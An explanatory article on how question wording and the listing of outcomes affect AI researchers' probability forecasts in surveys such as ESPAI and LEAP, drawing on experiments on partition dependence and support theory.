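# Framing and partition effects in surveys of AI researchers' probability judgments

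## What the surveys ask and what consistent answers would look like

Since at least 2009, research groups have surveyed AI researchers about when machines will match human abilities and what will happen to society afterwards. The researchers' answers depend partly on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked one group of researchers how likely events were to happen by given years, and another group in what year the same events would reach given probabilities. The first group gave later forecasts. The probability that people assign to an outcome may also depend on which alternatives are listed with it, an effect that psychologists call partition dependence.

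Both effects primarily concern consistency, meaning whether a person would express the same opinion if a surveyor asked for it in another way. This is separate from accuracy, because a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still badly wrong.

### Probabilities and dates

A subjective probability is a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how strongly a person believes something. It need not be based on records of past events. One common way to interpret the number is as a fair price for a bet. A gardener who gives rain tomorrow a 30% chance would consider 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. A neighbour could give the same rain a 60% chance without either of them making a logical mistake. But one person's probabilities can be inconsistent with each other, for example if the gardener gives rain a 30% chance and no rain an 80% chance, or gives rain before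 noon a higher chance than rain at some point in the day.

A forecast of when something will happen needs more than one number. Suppose a flood will some day close a village's bridge. For every number of years *t*, a resident has some probability *F(t)* that the first such flood will have come by then. These probabilities form a curve called a cumulative distribution function, which can rise or stay flat as *t* increases but cannot fall, because a flood that comes within ten years also comes within twenty.

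Suppose the resident thinks the village has an even chance of getting through any twenty-year stretch without a flood. The probability of a flood within *t* years is then *F(t)* = 1 − (1/2)^(*t*/20). In a fixed-year question, the surveyor names a number of years and the resident gives the probability. In a fixed-probability question, the surveyor names a probability and the resident solves the same equation for *t* to give the number of years.

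| Form of question | The surveyor names | The resident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-year | 10 years | 29% |
| Fixed-year | 20 years | 50% |
| Fixed-year | 40 years | 75% |
| Fixed-probability | 10% | 3 years |
| Fixed-probability | 50% | 20 years |
| Fixed-probability | 90% | 66 years |

The point (20 years, 50%) is in both halves of the table, and the other four points are elsewhere on the same curve. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) therefore call the two forms logically equivalent, apart from the points each one samples, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* A consistent respondent's answers to both forms would all lie on a single curve.

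The two forms sample different points, so researchers can compare the raw answers directly only where those points coincide. Grace and her co-authors therefore fit a curve to each respondent's three answers. They use gamma curves, which have two adjustable parameters and rise from 0% towards 100%, and choose the one that minimises the squared distance to the three points. They then average the individual curves. The group's forecast is the year at which the average curve crosses 50%.

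The flood curve is a gamma curve, so fitting one to either half of the table would recover it exactly. Gamma curves fit other beliefs less well. Someone who sees a 30% chance that an event will never happen has a curve that levels off at 70%, so they have no year to give for 90%, but every gamma curve keeps rising past 70%. Fitting could therefore produce a modest gap between the two forms even when respondents are consistent.

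### Wordings, lists and suppositions

A framing effect is a difference in answers between two questions that are logically equivalent, or nearly so. For example, passengers might rate a railway more highly after reading that nine in ten trains arrive on time than after reading that one in ten arrives late, even though the two statements mean the same thing.

A partition is a set of mutually exclusive outcomes into which a question divides the possibilities. Someone asked how a colleague will get to work tomorrow might divide 100% among "by car", "by bus", "by bicycle" and "anything else". The last option is a catch-all, which covers every outcome not listed, including walking, taking the train and staying at home. If the questioner splits "by bus" into "by the number 7" and "by some other bus", the probabilities of the two new options should add up to the original probability of "by bus",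 and the probability of "by car" should not change.

Some questions to AI researchers have this structure. In the questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" through "more or less neutral" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the last. The list has no catch-all and hardly needs one, because the five grades cover the whole scale from good to bad. The surveyors still chose to use five grades, two on either side of neutral, when they could have offered three or split the bad end more finely.

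A conditional probability is the probability of one thing, assuming that another is true. The probability that the pavement is wet, assuming that it rained overnight, is close to 100%. The probability that it rained overnight, assuming that the pavement is wet, is lower, because a street-cleaning lorry may have gone past. Conditional questions are routine in the AI surveys. Respondents to the five-grade question, for instance, must assume that machines able to outdo human workers at everything will exist at some point, even if they think this unlikely.

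A conditional probability is called a likelihood when the supposition is a hypothesis and the other event is something one could observe. For example, the likelihood of seeing a neighbour's kitchen light on at nine in the evening might be 90% if the neighbour is at home and 30% if the neighbour is away, since some people leave a lamp on a timer. These two figures need not add up to 100%, because they belong to different suppositions, but the figures within one supposition must. If the neighbour is at home, a 90% chance of light leaves 10% for darkness. "Light" and "darkness" form a partition, and the person judging has to divide 100% between them twice, once for each hypothesis.

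The likelihood ratio is the first likelihood divided by the second, here 90/30, or 3. It measures how far the observation should move an opinion. In odds form the rule is

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

After seeing the light, an observer who began with even odds that the neighbour was at home should move to odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. One who began at 1 to 3, knowing that the neighbour often travels, should move to even odds. The two observers still disagree about how likely the neighbour is to be at home, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is.

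### The two surveys

Most of the evidence on framing among AI researchers comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the Berkeley research group AI Impacts has run four times. Its organisers contact researchers who have published at leading AI venues and do not select experts by reputation. In 2016 they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 responded. The 2022 survey drew on the same two conferences and had 738 respondents. In 2023 the organisers expanded the survey to six venues and contacted around 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 took part.

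The main questions are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL is reached when every occupation could be fully automated. For both, the organisers tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They also ask when AI will be able to do narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling a LEGO set. The 2023 survey included 39 of these tasks, and each respondent saw four.

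AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's method that lead author Katja Grace posted in October 2025, explains that software sends each respondent down a random path, so nobody answers every question and most questions reach between 5% and 50% of the sample. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, get fixed-year timing questions and the other half get fixed-probability ones. Each person keeps the same form throughout to avoid confusion. In 2023 the HLMI question received 1,714 answers, or roughly 850 in each form, and the FAOL question received 774.

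The latest published results are from 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Grace's guide described the results as coming soon, but they still appear to be unpublished in December 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), a review, lists the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds among the major surveys but has no entry for 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to elicit and score predictions, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, chosen for their standing, who receive a new survey each month. Members of the public also answer, as do about 60 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records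 in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with an estimated 15 for ESPAI in 2022, and gave written reasons for their numbers.

On many questions, LEAP panelists estimate an uncertain quantity, such as the share of American working hours that AI will assist in 2030, by giving the three values they think it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. This is the fixed-probability form applied to amounts instead of dates. LEAP also includes a partition question, in which panelists divide 100% among slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030.

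### What a difference between groups can establish

Suppose two groups of researchers give different dates for HLMI, one answering in the fixed-year form and the other in the fixed-probability form. If the groups came from separate surveys, the gap could have many causes. One survey might have reached more senior people, or gone out after a year of startling progress. Randomly assigning the forms within one survey removes these explanations, because each group then gets a similar mix of optimists and pessimists, professors and students, and people who differ in ways nobody thought to measure. Some imbalance will remain by luck, but it shrinks as the groups grow, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap luck would plausibly produce. A gap well beyond that size must come from what the organisers did differently to the two groups.

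The 2023 response rate of 15% raises a fair question about whether the respondents represent the field, but it does not undermine the comparison between forms, because the software divides up only the people who responded. The comparison could be biased if one form drove away more people than the other, but few people quit or skipped questions. AI Impacts reports that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the final page, and that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Even the most-skipped question, on the number of years until machines could replace AI researchers, had answers from 90%.

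Random assignment isolates the effect of the whole difference in treatment, which can include more than the difference in wording that interests the reader. A respondent who reaches a fixed-year question about laundry late in the survey has already answered several others in the same form, so any gap on the laundry question may partly reflect those earlier questions. The comparison of HLMI with FAOL is even less controlled. Grace and colleagues point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents also reached the FAOL question only after estimating when four named occupations would be automated, along with a fifth that they had picked as likely to be among the last. A gap between the two groups therefore reflects the combined effect of the wording, the instruction and the earlier questions, and randomisation cannot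 separate them.

Comparing the groups' averages also can't identify which respondents are inconsistent, because each respondent answers only one form. Suppose the fixed-year group's average date is ten years later than the other group's. Switching to the fixed-year form might make everyone's date ten years later. It might instead make half the dates twenty years later and leave the rest unchanged, or make half thirty years later and half ten years earlier. All of these would produce the same average gap. Even if the two groups had identical averages, individual respondents' dates could still shift between forms in ways that cancel out.

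If every respondent would have answered both forms of the question from one curve, two large random groups, each given one form, would produce nearly the same aggregate forecast, apart from chance and fitting error. A gap too large for these to explain shows that at least some respondents' answers depend on the form of the question. It doesn't show how many or which ones, and any of them may still have given three answers that fit a rising curve perfectly.

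To detect inconsistency in an individual, a surveyor would have to ask the same person both forms of the question. Someone who has just written "20 years" beside 50% may simply write 50% when the next question asks for the chance within 20 years, in order to look consistent. After a long interval, people remember their first answer less well, but they may also have learned something new. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's first repeated question, on AI's impact on society by 2040, which panelists answered in the summer of 2025 and again in the eighth wave. Any panelist who changed their answer may have had good reason to do so.

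## The gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability answers

The gap is visible in the raw answers. Suppose half of a group would name 40 years or fewer as the time by which HLMI is 50% likely. If everyone is consistent, that half would also give HLMI at least a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, and the other half would give it less. A median of 40 years for the 50% question should therefore come with a median of 50% for the 40-year question. This holds whatever the shape of each person's probability curve, as long as people who think HLMI may never arrive can say so.

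### The surveys of 2016 and 2019

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), researchers asked how soon there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. These answers can be compared directly only because of a typing error. The organisers meant to ask about 10, 20 and 50 years, as they did for other milestones, but the HLMI question said 40 instead of 50. They kept the 40 in later rounds so that the results would stay comparable.

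Some respondents also forecast when machines could take over particular occupations. The table lists every case in which the fixed-probability group's median year was one that the fixed-year group also judged.

| Event | Years ahead | Chance implied by fixed-probability median | Fixed-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Surgeon | 10 | 10% | 5% |
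| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Occupation picked as among the last | 50 | 10% | 3.5% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 10% | 3% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |

The fixed-year figure is lower in eight rows and equal in one. These rows are weaker evidence than they look, because the same people answered all the occupation questions and only 97 gave a forecast for full automation. But AI Impacts found a difference in the same direction for most of the narrower tasks. It also found one in earlier pilots on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online jobs, so the effect is not limited to AI researchers.

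Grace and colleagues estimated the gap in 2016 with a regression that held gender, citations, seniority and region constant. Respondents given the fixed-probability form estimated times to HLMI about 29% shorter (p = .044, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time). The regional difference was larger in the same regression. Researchers with a first degree from North America estimated times nearly three times as long as those with one from Asia.

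*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from late 2019. Its main sample of 289 researchers forecast an easier milestone than HLMI, in which machines outdo the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The fixed-probability form again produced shorter forecasts, apparently by 43% rather than the 57% stated in the paper. The regression predicts the logarithm of the time, and a coefficient of −0.57 on that scale multiplies the time by about 0.57. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites the result to add that it would not survive a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers test many variables at once. The result is therefore fragile on its own, though it is in the same direction as the others.

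The 2019 team also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, giving each the same form as before and keeping the original definition of HLMI. The 27 people with the fixed-probability form gave a median of 40 years for a 50% chance of HLMI, while the 22 with the fixed-year form gave a median probability of 10% for HLMI within 40 years. The groups are tiny, but the gap is wider than in 2016. The fixed-year group had become more pessimistic about timing since 2016 (p = .03), while the fixed-probability group showed no detectable change (p = .86).

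### The 2023 survey

The best measurement of this gap comes from 2023, when 875 researchers answered the HLMI question in the fixed-probability form and 837 in the fixed-year form. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers.

| Form | The surveyor names | Median answer | 15th to 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probability | 10% | 5 years | 2 to 20 years |
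| Fixed-probability | 50% | 20 years | 7 to 50 years |
| Fixed-probability | 90% | 50 years | 15 to 100 years |
| Fixed-year | 10 years | 10% | 0% to 50% |
| Fixed-year | 20 years | 30% | 4% to 75% |
| Fixed-year | 40 years | 50% | 10% to 95% |

The fixed-year medians take twice as long to reach the same probabilities: 10 years instead of 5 for a 10% chance, and 40 instead of 20 for a 50% chance. At 20 years, the fixed-probability median implies a 50% chance, while the fixed-year median is 30%. The 2016 answers showed the same two percentages at 40 years, so the gap had not closed even though researchers now expected HLMI much sooner. With more than 800 people in each randomly assigned group, chance is very unlikely to explain a difference of 20 percentage points.

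Grace and colleagues found the same doubling after fitting and averaging individual curves. The fixed-probability group's forecast reached 50% after 17 years and the fixed-year group's after 34. This 17-year gap between question forms is larger than the 13-year drop in the two groups' combined forecast, from 37 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023, after an eventful year of AI progress.

The gamma curves behind these aggregates generally cannot pass through all three of a respondent's points, and Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor. But replacing the gamma curves with curves that pass through every point barely changed the overall forecast. The raw medians also show the doubling, so the fitting cannot have created it.

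The gap also appears for nearer milestones. For the job of retail salesperson, the fixed-year group's median chance of automation by 2043 was 50%. In the fixed-probability group, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier year as the date for a 50% chance. The difference was smaller for full automation of labor, at least at low probabilities. The median date for a 10% chance was 40 years away in the fixed-probability group, while the fixed-year group's median chance reached 10% at 50 years.

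### A survey that found no difference

One survey of AI researchers did not reproduce the effect. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning that it perceives or feels things from its own point of view (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Each respondent answered in either the fixed-year or the fixed-probability form. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the forms in the year at which the curve crossed 50% (p = .882).

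The raw medians agree less. Researchers given the fixed-probability form had median years of 2030, 2050 and 2100 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Those given the fixed-year form had median chances of 1% that such a system already existed, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. For 2100, then, the fixed-probability form implies 90% and the fixed-year form gives 70%. The gap was larger among the public, whose median year for a 90% chance was 2075 in the fixed-probability form, but whose median chance by 2100 was only 60% in the fixed-year form. The researchers' answers are closer for earlier years. A straight line between the fixed-probability medians for 2030 and 2050 gives 18% in 2034, slightly below the fixed-year group's 25%.

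The fixed-year answers start at least as high as the fixed-probability answers and end lower, and a test at the 50% point can miss that difference. The test also depends heavily on the fitted curves, because the fixed-year form had no date between 2034 and 2100, and for many respondents the 50% year must fall between those dates. A straight line between the researchers' two medians crosses 50% in about 2071, but a curve that rises quickly and then flattens could pass through the same two points and cross more than ten years earlier. The choice of curve mattered little in the 2023 HLMI data, where the fixed years were 10, 20 and 40 years away, but here it could hide or create a gap.

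The sample was also different. The test must have combined researchers with the public, because its statistic of 154,202 is larger than 582 researchers alone could produce. The mixed sample probably does not explain the result, since members of the public had shown the usual gap in the 2016 pilots, but the p-value applies to both groups combined rather than to AI researchers alone.

The topic may matter more, because a forecast of HLMI is largely a forecast of engineering progress, while a forecast of subjective experience also depends on whether a machine could have it at all. Some respondents thought that existing systems might already have it, since the researchers' average for 2024 was 12% and their median was 1%. Someone who is mostly unsure whether machines can feel has less reason to expect steady progress towards it, so the form of the question may affect their answers less. This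 explanation is speculative, since nobody has asked the same researchers about both topics in both forms. The survey does show that the gap can vary with the subject and the dates offered, so analysts can't use the doubling in the HLMI data as a conversion factor elsewhere.

### No room for "never"

Zhang and colleagues listed the cause of the gap as a question for future research. One possible cause is that people answering a fixed-probability question are asked for a year even if they think the probability will level off below the stated value. Such a person may write a year anyway and so appear more confident than they are. In the fixed-year form, they can write 10%, 20% and 30%.

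Dreksler and colleagues suspected this problem in their own survey, where respondents to the fixed-probability form could not choose "never". A separate question asked how likely it was that AI systems would never have subjective experience. The AI researchers' median answer was 10% and their mean was 29%. At least half of them therefore had no correct year to give for a 90% chance, yet the median year given for a 90% chance was 2100. The missing option would explain why the two forms in this survey agree about the near future but disagree at 2100.

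In the 2023 HLMI survey, people could type "never" or "infinity", and the organisers replaced such answers with 100 million years. Judging by the means, few people gave these answers. Just one among 875 respondents would raise the mean by about 114,000 years. The mean for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, so at most four people answered this way. The mean for a 50% chance was 1,310 years, so nobody did. Perhaps hardly anyone doubted that HLMI would arrive, or perhaps the doubters did not realise they could type a word where the question asked for a number.

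Even many silent doubters could not easily have produced the HLMI gap. A doubter who answers the 50% question with "500 years" is still above the median, as "never" would have been, so the median changes only if doubters write earlier years than the typical respondent. The gap also appears at the 10% level, where "never" is the right answer only for someone who gives HLMI less than a 10% chance of ever happening, and at most 15% of the fixed-year group gave it less than 10% even within 40 years. The gap is also large for retail sales, although more than a quarter of the fixed-year group were certain that machines could do the job within 50 years.

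Offering a "never" option to a random half of the fixed-probability group would directly measure the effect of omitting it. If the omission matters, adding the option should narrow the gap between fixed-year and fixed-probability answers most at the 90% probability level, somewhat at 50% and hardly at all at 10%.

### Stated years as anchors

People who estimate a number often stay too close to one they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. A fixed-year question shows respondents three time horizons, whereas a fixed-probability question shows none. Someone who reads "10 years, 20 years, 50 years" beside a modest task may infer that its timescale is decades, or may spread their answers over the range, with a low probability for the first horizon and a high one for the last.

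The 2016 and 2019 surveys provide an accidental test. For narrow tasks, the fixed-year questions asked about 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 but 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019, so ten years went from being the shortest period to the longest. Zhang and colleagues report the medians for both surveys. The table shows the four tasks that appeared in both surveys and had a median of exactly 10 years to a 50% chance in the 2019 fixed-probability group.

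| Task | 2016: years to 50% | 2016: chance within 10 years | 2019: years to 50% | 2019: chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 55% | 10 | 80% |
| Recognise an object seen once | 8 | 25% | 10 | 60% |
| Write a good history essay | 7 | 25% | 10 | 85% |
| Write simple Python code | 10 | 50% | 10 | 70% |

In the fixed-probability form, the forecasts became later or stayed the same, while in the fixed-year form, the chance within ten years rose for every task. By 2019 the usual gap had reversed at ten years. A median of 10 years in the fixed-probability form should correspond to 50% in the fixed-year form, but all four fixed-year figures were higher. The same was true of a fifth task, new in 2019, cars that drive better than the median human. Its fixed-probability median was 10 years, and the fixed-year group gave 70%. At five years, the middle of the three periods,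 the gap was still in the usual direction for translation, speech transcription and winning a hacking contest. All three had a median of 5 years to a 50% chance, but the fixed-year group gave them 30%, 40% and 20%. The gap was reversed for sorting unfamiliar images into groups, which the fixed-year group put at 80%.

Each of these numbers rests on 11 to 25 answers, so a few unusual respondents could have moved any of them. The wording also changed between the 2016 survey, which asked when a task would be feasible, and the 2019 survey, which asked when someone would achieve it and make it public. The essay task also went from high-school to college level. But harder wording should make the answers to both forms later, so it does not explain why they moved in opposite directions. Anchoring does explain this, and the table is the best evidence of anchoring among AI researchers.

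A pull towards the years offered explains the gap less well for distant events. In 2016 the fixed-probability group gave a median of 90 years for a 50% chance of full automation, far beyond the 10, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-year question. A pull towards those years should have made the fixed-year forecasts earlier, but they were later. The 2023 HLMI answers are also hard to explain this way. The fixed-probability median for a 50% chance was 20 years, which was also the middle year in the fixed-year question. If the fixed-year group had spread their answers over the range, they would have given that year about 50%, but they gave it 30%.

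A better test would keep the wording the same and randomly ask some respondents about 5, 10 and 20 years and others about 20, 50 and 100. Both groups would estimate the chance of the event within 20 years. If the stated years act as anchors, that estimate should be higher when 20 is the last year on the list than when it is the first. Neither the lack of a "never" option nor a tendency to answer 0% would produce that difference.

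### The easy zero

Respondents can also answer a fixed-year question with almost no thought. Someone who feels that full automation is a long way off can put the chance within ten years at 0% without deciding whether it is nearer to one in fifty or one in a million. The fixed-probability form does not allow this, because respondents must imagine the event becoming 10% likely and say when that would happen.

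Respondents often give 0% for remote events. In 2016 the median chance of automating AI research within ten years was 0%, and for the occupation that respondents had named as among the last to be automated, the median was 0% at both 10 and 20 years. In 2023 the median for full automation within ten years was again 0%, and at least 15% of respondents gave 0% even for 50 years. Taken literally, a 0% chance within 50 years means that the respondent is certain the event won't happen in that time.

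Many of these zeros may still be small probabilities rounded down. In the 2023 fixed-probability group, at least 15% of respondents thought full automation would not reach even a 10% chance for a century or more, and people with that view might reasonably round their 50-year probability to zero. Rounding up to 100% would narrow the gap. More than a quarter of respondents gave retail automation a 100% chance within 50 years, and any carelessness in those answers makes the fixed-year forecasts earlier.

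For HLMI, too few respondents answered 0% to explain the whole gap. In the 2023 survey, fewer than 15% of the fixed-year group gave a 0% chance of HLMI within 20 years. Discarding all of those answers would move the median to roughly the 58th percentile of the original answers, which is about 40% if answers are evenly spread between the published percentiles. That would close about half of the gap with the fixed-probability form's 50%.

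It would also exaggerate the effect, because the people who answer 0% include those who sincerely expect HLMI to arrive latest, and their counterparts in the fixed-probability group would remain. A fair test again needs random assignment. Surveyors could give some respondents the usual box and others a list of small odds, such as 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million. If easy zeros cause the gap, the list should raise the lowest answers and leave answers of 20% or 30% unchanged.

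The three explanations are compatible, and surveyors could test them in a single experiment by independently varying the "never" button, the stated years and the list of odds. On present evidence, the missing "never" button fits best at high probabilities, anchoring fits best for near-term tasks, and the ease of answering zero fits best for remote events. None of them clearly explains the doubling for HLMI in 2023, which is as large at 10% as at 50%.

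### Asking "whether" before "when"

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey of April and May 2026 addressed the "never" problem with two questions. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the year this would happen, assuming it does. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of human professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks involved, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

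The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming that it arrives, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Panelists who doubt that AGI will ever arrive can express that doubt in the first answer instead of distorting the second.

The drawback is that a reader can easily mistake 2050 for the year by which the overall chance of AGI reaches 50%. The overall probability is the product of the answers to the two steps. Someone who gave the median answers would put the chance of AGI at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, by 2065. Their overall chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s. This is only a guide to the panel as a whole, because the panelist with the median probability may not be the one with the median year, and the product of two medians is not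 generally the median of the products.

The first step is a fixed-year question about 2100, so anchoring could still affect it. The remaining 20% also combines three possibilities: AGI never arrives, it arrives after 2100, or it arrives but most of the panel does not agree that it has. To measure how much the extra step changes the forecasts, LEAP would have to ask a random part of the panel the ordinary one-step question at the same time.

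## The view that people spread probability evenly over the outcomes listed

The list of outcomes could affect answers to any question about probability, whereas a missing "never" option and a set of stated years can distort answers only to questions about timing. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people typically start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed outcome the same probability, and then adjust too little for what they know about the outcomes.

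Suppose a spectator has to say how likely the red boat is to win a race between five boats. If the organiser lists all five, a spectator who knows nothing about them might fairly say 20%. If the organiser instead lists only "the red boat" and "some other boat", an even split gives the red boat 50%. A spectator who has heard that the red boat is slow would adjust down from 20% with the first list and from 50% with the second. If both adjustments are too small, the second answer will be higher, although the race and the spectator's knowledge are the same.

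### Missing branches and longer descriptions

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes an early experiment about why cars fail to start. Participants saw a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Some saw a full tree with six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, plus a catch-all, "all other problems". Others saw a tree that lacked three of the named branches. Both groups estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

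People who saw the full tree put about 39% of failures under three branches that one of the shorter trees left out, and another 8% under the catch-all. All of these failures belong in the shorter tree's catch-all, so people who saw that tree should have put about 47% there. They put 14%, close to the 13% expected if they had forgotten the missing causes and scaled up their other estimates to fill the gap. Experienced garage mechanics also overlooked omissions. People judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

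An even split would produce this pattern, because dividing a branch in two gives it two shares, while a catch-all gets one share however much it covers. But the pattern could also arise because named causes come to mind more easily than unnamed ones, because people are unsure where a particular fault belongs, or because they take the list as a hint about which causes matter. Fox and Clemen argue from five of their own studies that these other explanations cannot fully account for the effect of the partition.

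Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general theory on the idea that descriptions bring evidence to mind. People attach probabilities to descriptions of events, they propose, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description *A* has some support, *s(A)*, which represents how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

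*P(A rather than B)* = *s(A)* / (*s(A)* + *s(B)*).

Unpacking a description usually increases its support. In one of their studies, students estimated the probability that a random death was due to various causes. The average for "natural causes" was 58%, but the averages for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. Unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability, because a larger *s(B)* makes the fraction smaller. With two descriptions, the formula makes the probabilities add up to 100%. When people judge three or more possibilities one at a time, the total usually exceeds 100%, because each judgment compares one named possibility with all the others lumped together.

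Tversky and Koehler tested whether people overestimate a named outcome because they assume a surveyor would only name something likely. They had participants take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A telephone number gives no hint about family size, yet the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Support theory and the even-split account can both explain why a longer list changes the answers. The effect depends on what the entries bring to mind under support theory, and on how many entries there are under the even-split account.

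### Will Sunday be the hottest day?

An experimenter can tell the accounts apart by changing the number of outcomes that people consider without naming new ones. Fox and Rottenstreich did this in 2003 with a question about the weather. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two outcomes. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Splitting probability evenly gives Sunday 50% in the first case and about 14% in the second.

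The original samples were small, with 94 people answering this question and two similar ones. Of the people whose wording suggested a full list, 49% gave the even split for that list, compared with 19% of those who had the yes-or-no wording. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans, each of whom saw only one type of wording.

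| Event | Even split: yes-or-no wording | Even split: list wording | Median: yes-or-no wording | Median: list wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 14% | 24% | 15% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| IBM has the best day of 30 stocks | 50% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| A job applicant gets an offer | 50% | 10% | 70% | 50% |

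The medians differ in the predicted direction in every row, although the difference for the stock could easily be due to chance. On the weekday question, the list wording has the higher even split and also produced the higher answers, so list wording does not simply make people cautious. The job question shows that the effect can persist when people have relevant information, since participants knew that the employer would make ten offers to 100 applicants and had read part of a mostly favourable reference.

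The effects were generally smaller than in 2003, and one disappeared. Fox and Rottenstreich had people choose between $10 for certain and $50 if General Motors did best of the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index. With the yes-or-no wording, 23% took the bet, and with the list wording, 11% did. In the replication, which used IBM because General Motors had left the index, the figures were 21% and 24%, though this time nobody could win real money. Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records it as mixed.

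Few people given the yes-or-no wording seem to have split the probability evenly between the two answers. Only 19% put Sunday's chance within five percentage points of 50%, while 34% put it within five points of one in seven. Many had evidently thought of the seven days without prompting, so a surveyor who writes a yes-or-no question can't assume that respondents start from 50%.

### Whether knowledge removes the effect

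In two of Fox and Clemen's studies, the bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject. In another, leading experts in decision analysis still showed it, even though eliciting probabilities is part of their profession. Similarly, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were better at allowing for branches missing from a fault tree, but still did not fully allow for them.

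Knowledge is hard to measure in such studies, and people who know more may differ in other ways. *Between Ignorance and Truth* (See, Fox and Rottenstreich, 2006) avoided both problems by controlling what people learned. Participants watched a series of objects, such as coloured shapes, that appeared with different frequencies, and then judged how likely particular colours or shapes were. Their answers fell between the frequencies they had seen and an even split over the possible values. The bias toward the even split was weaker among people who were more confident in what they had learned, but it was strong regardless of confidence when the experimenters made the even split especially prominent. The bias also appeared when the categories became prominent only after learning, through the wording of the question.

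*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a model from 2023, gives a reason why knowledge should weaken the pull. Suppose someone judges a probability by calling to mind *N* cases, *k* of which show the outcome, and has no prior reason to think any of the *n* outcomes more likely than another. Bayesian updating then gives

estimate = (*k* + *a*) / (*N* + *na*),

where *a* is a positive number that sets the strength of the even split. With *a* = 1 and five outcomes, someone who recalls ten cases, none of which shows the outcome, would give it about 7%. Someone who recalls 100 such cases would give it about 1%. On this view the pull is a sensible response to having little evidence, although the answer still depends on how the surveyor happened to divide the possibilities.

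AI researchers' expertise in machine learning is a weak reason to expect a small partition effect on questions about HLMI's long-run impact on humanity, because nobody has ever observed a society with HLMI.

### Two formulas for the pull

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treat a reported probability as a weighted average of the even split and the person's own estimate, *p*:

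report = *w* × 1/*n* + (1 − *w*) × *p*.

The weight *w* is 0 for someone unaffected by the list and 1 for someone who gives every outcome an equal share. In the replication of the weather question, the two even splits were 36 points apart and the medians 9 points apart, which implies a weight of about a quarter. The same calculation gives about 0.1 for the stock and about 0.5 for the weekday and the job. These figures are rough because they treat each group as one person, while some people may ignore the list and others may follow it completely.

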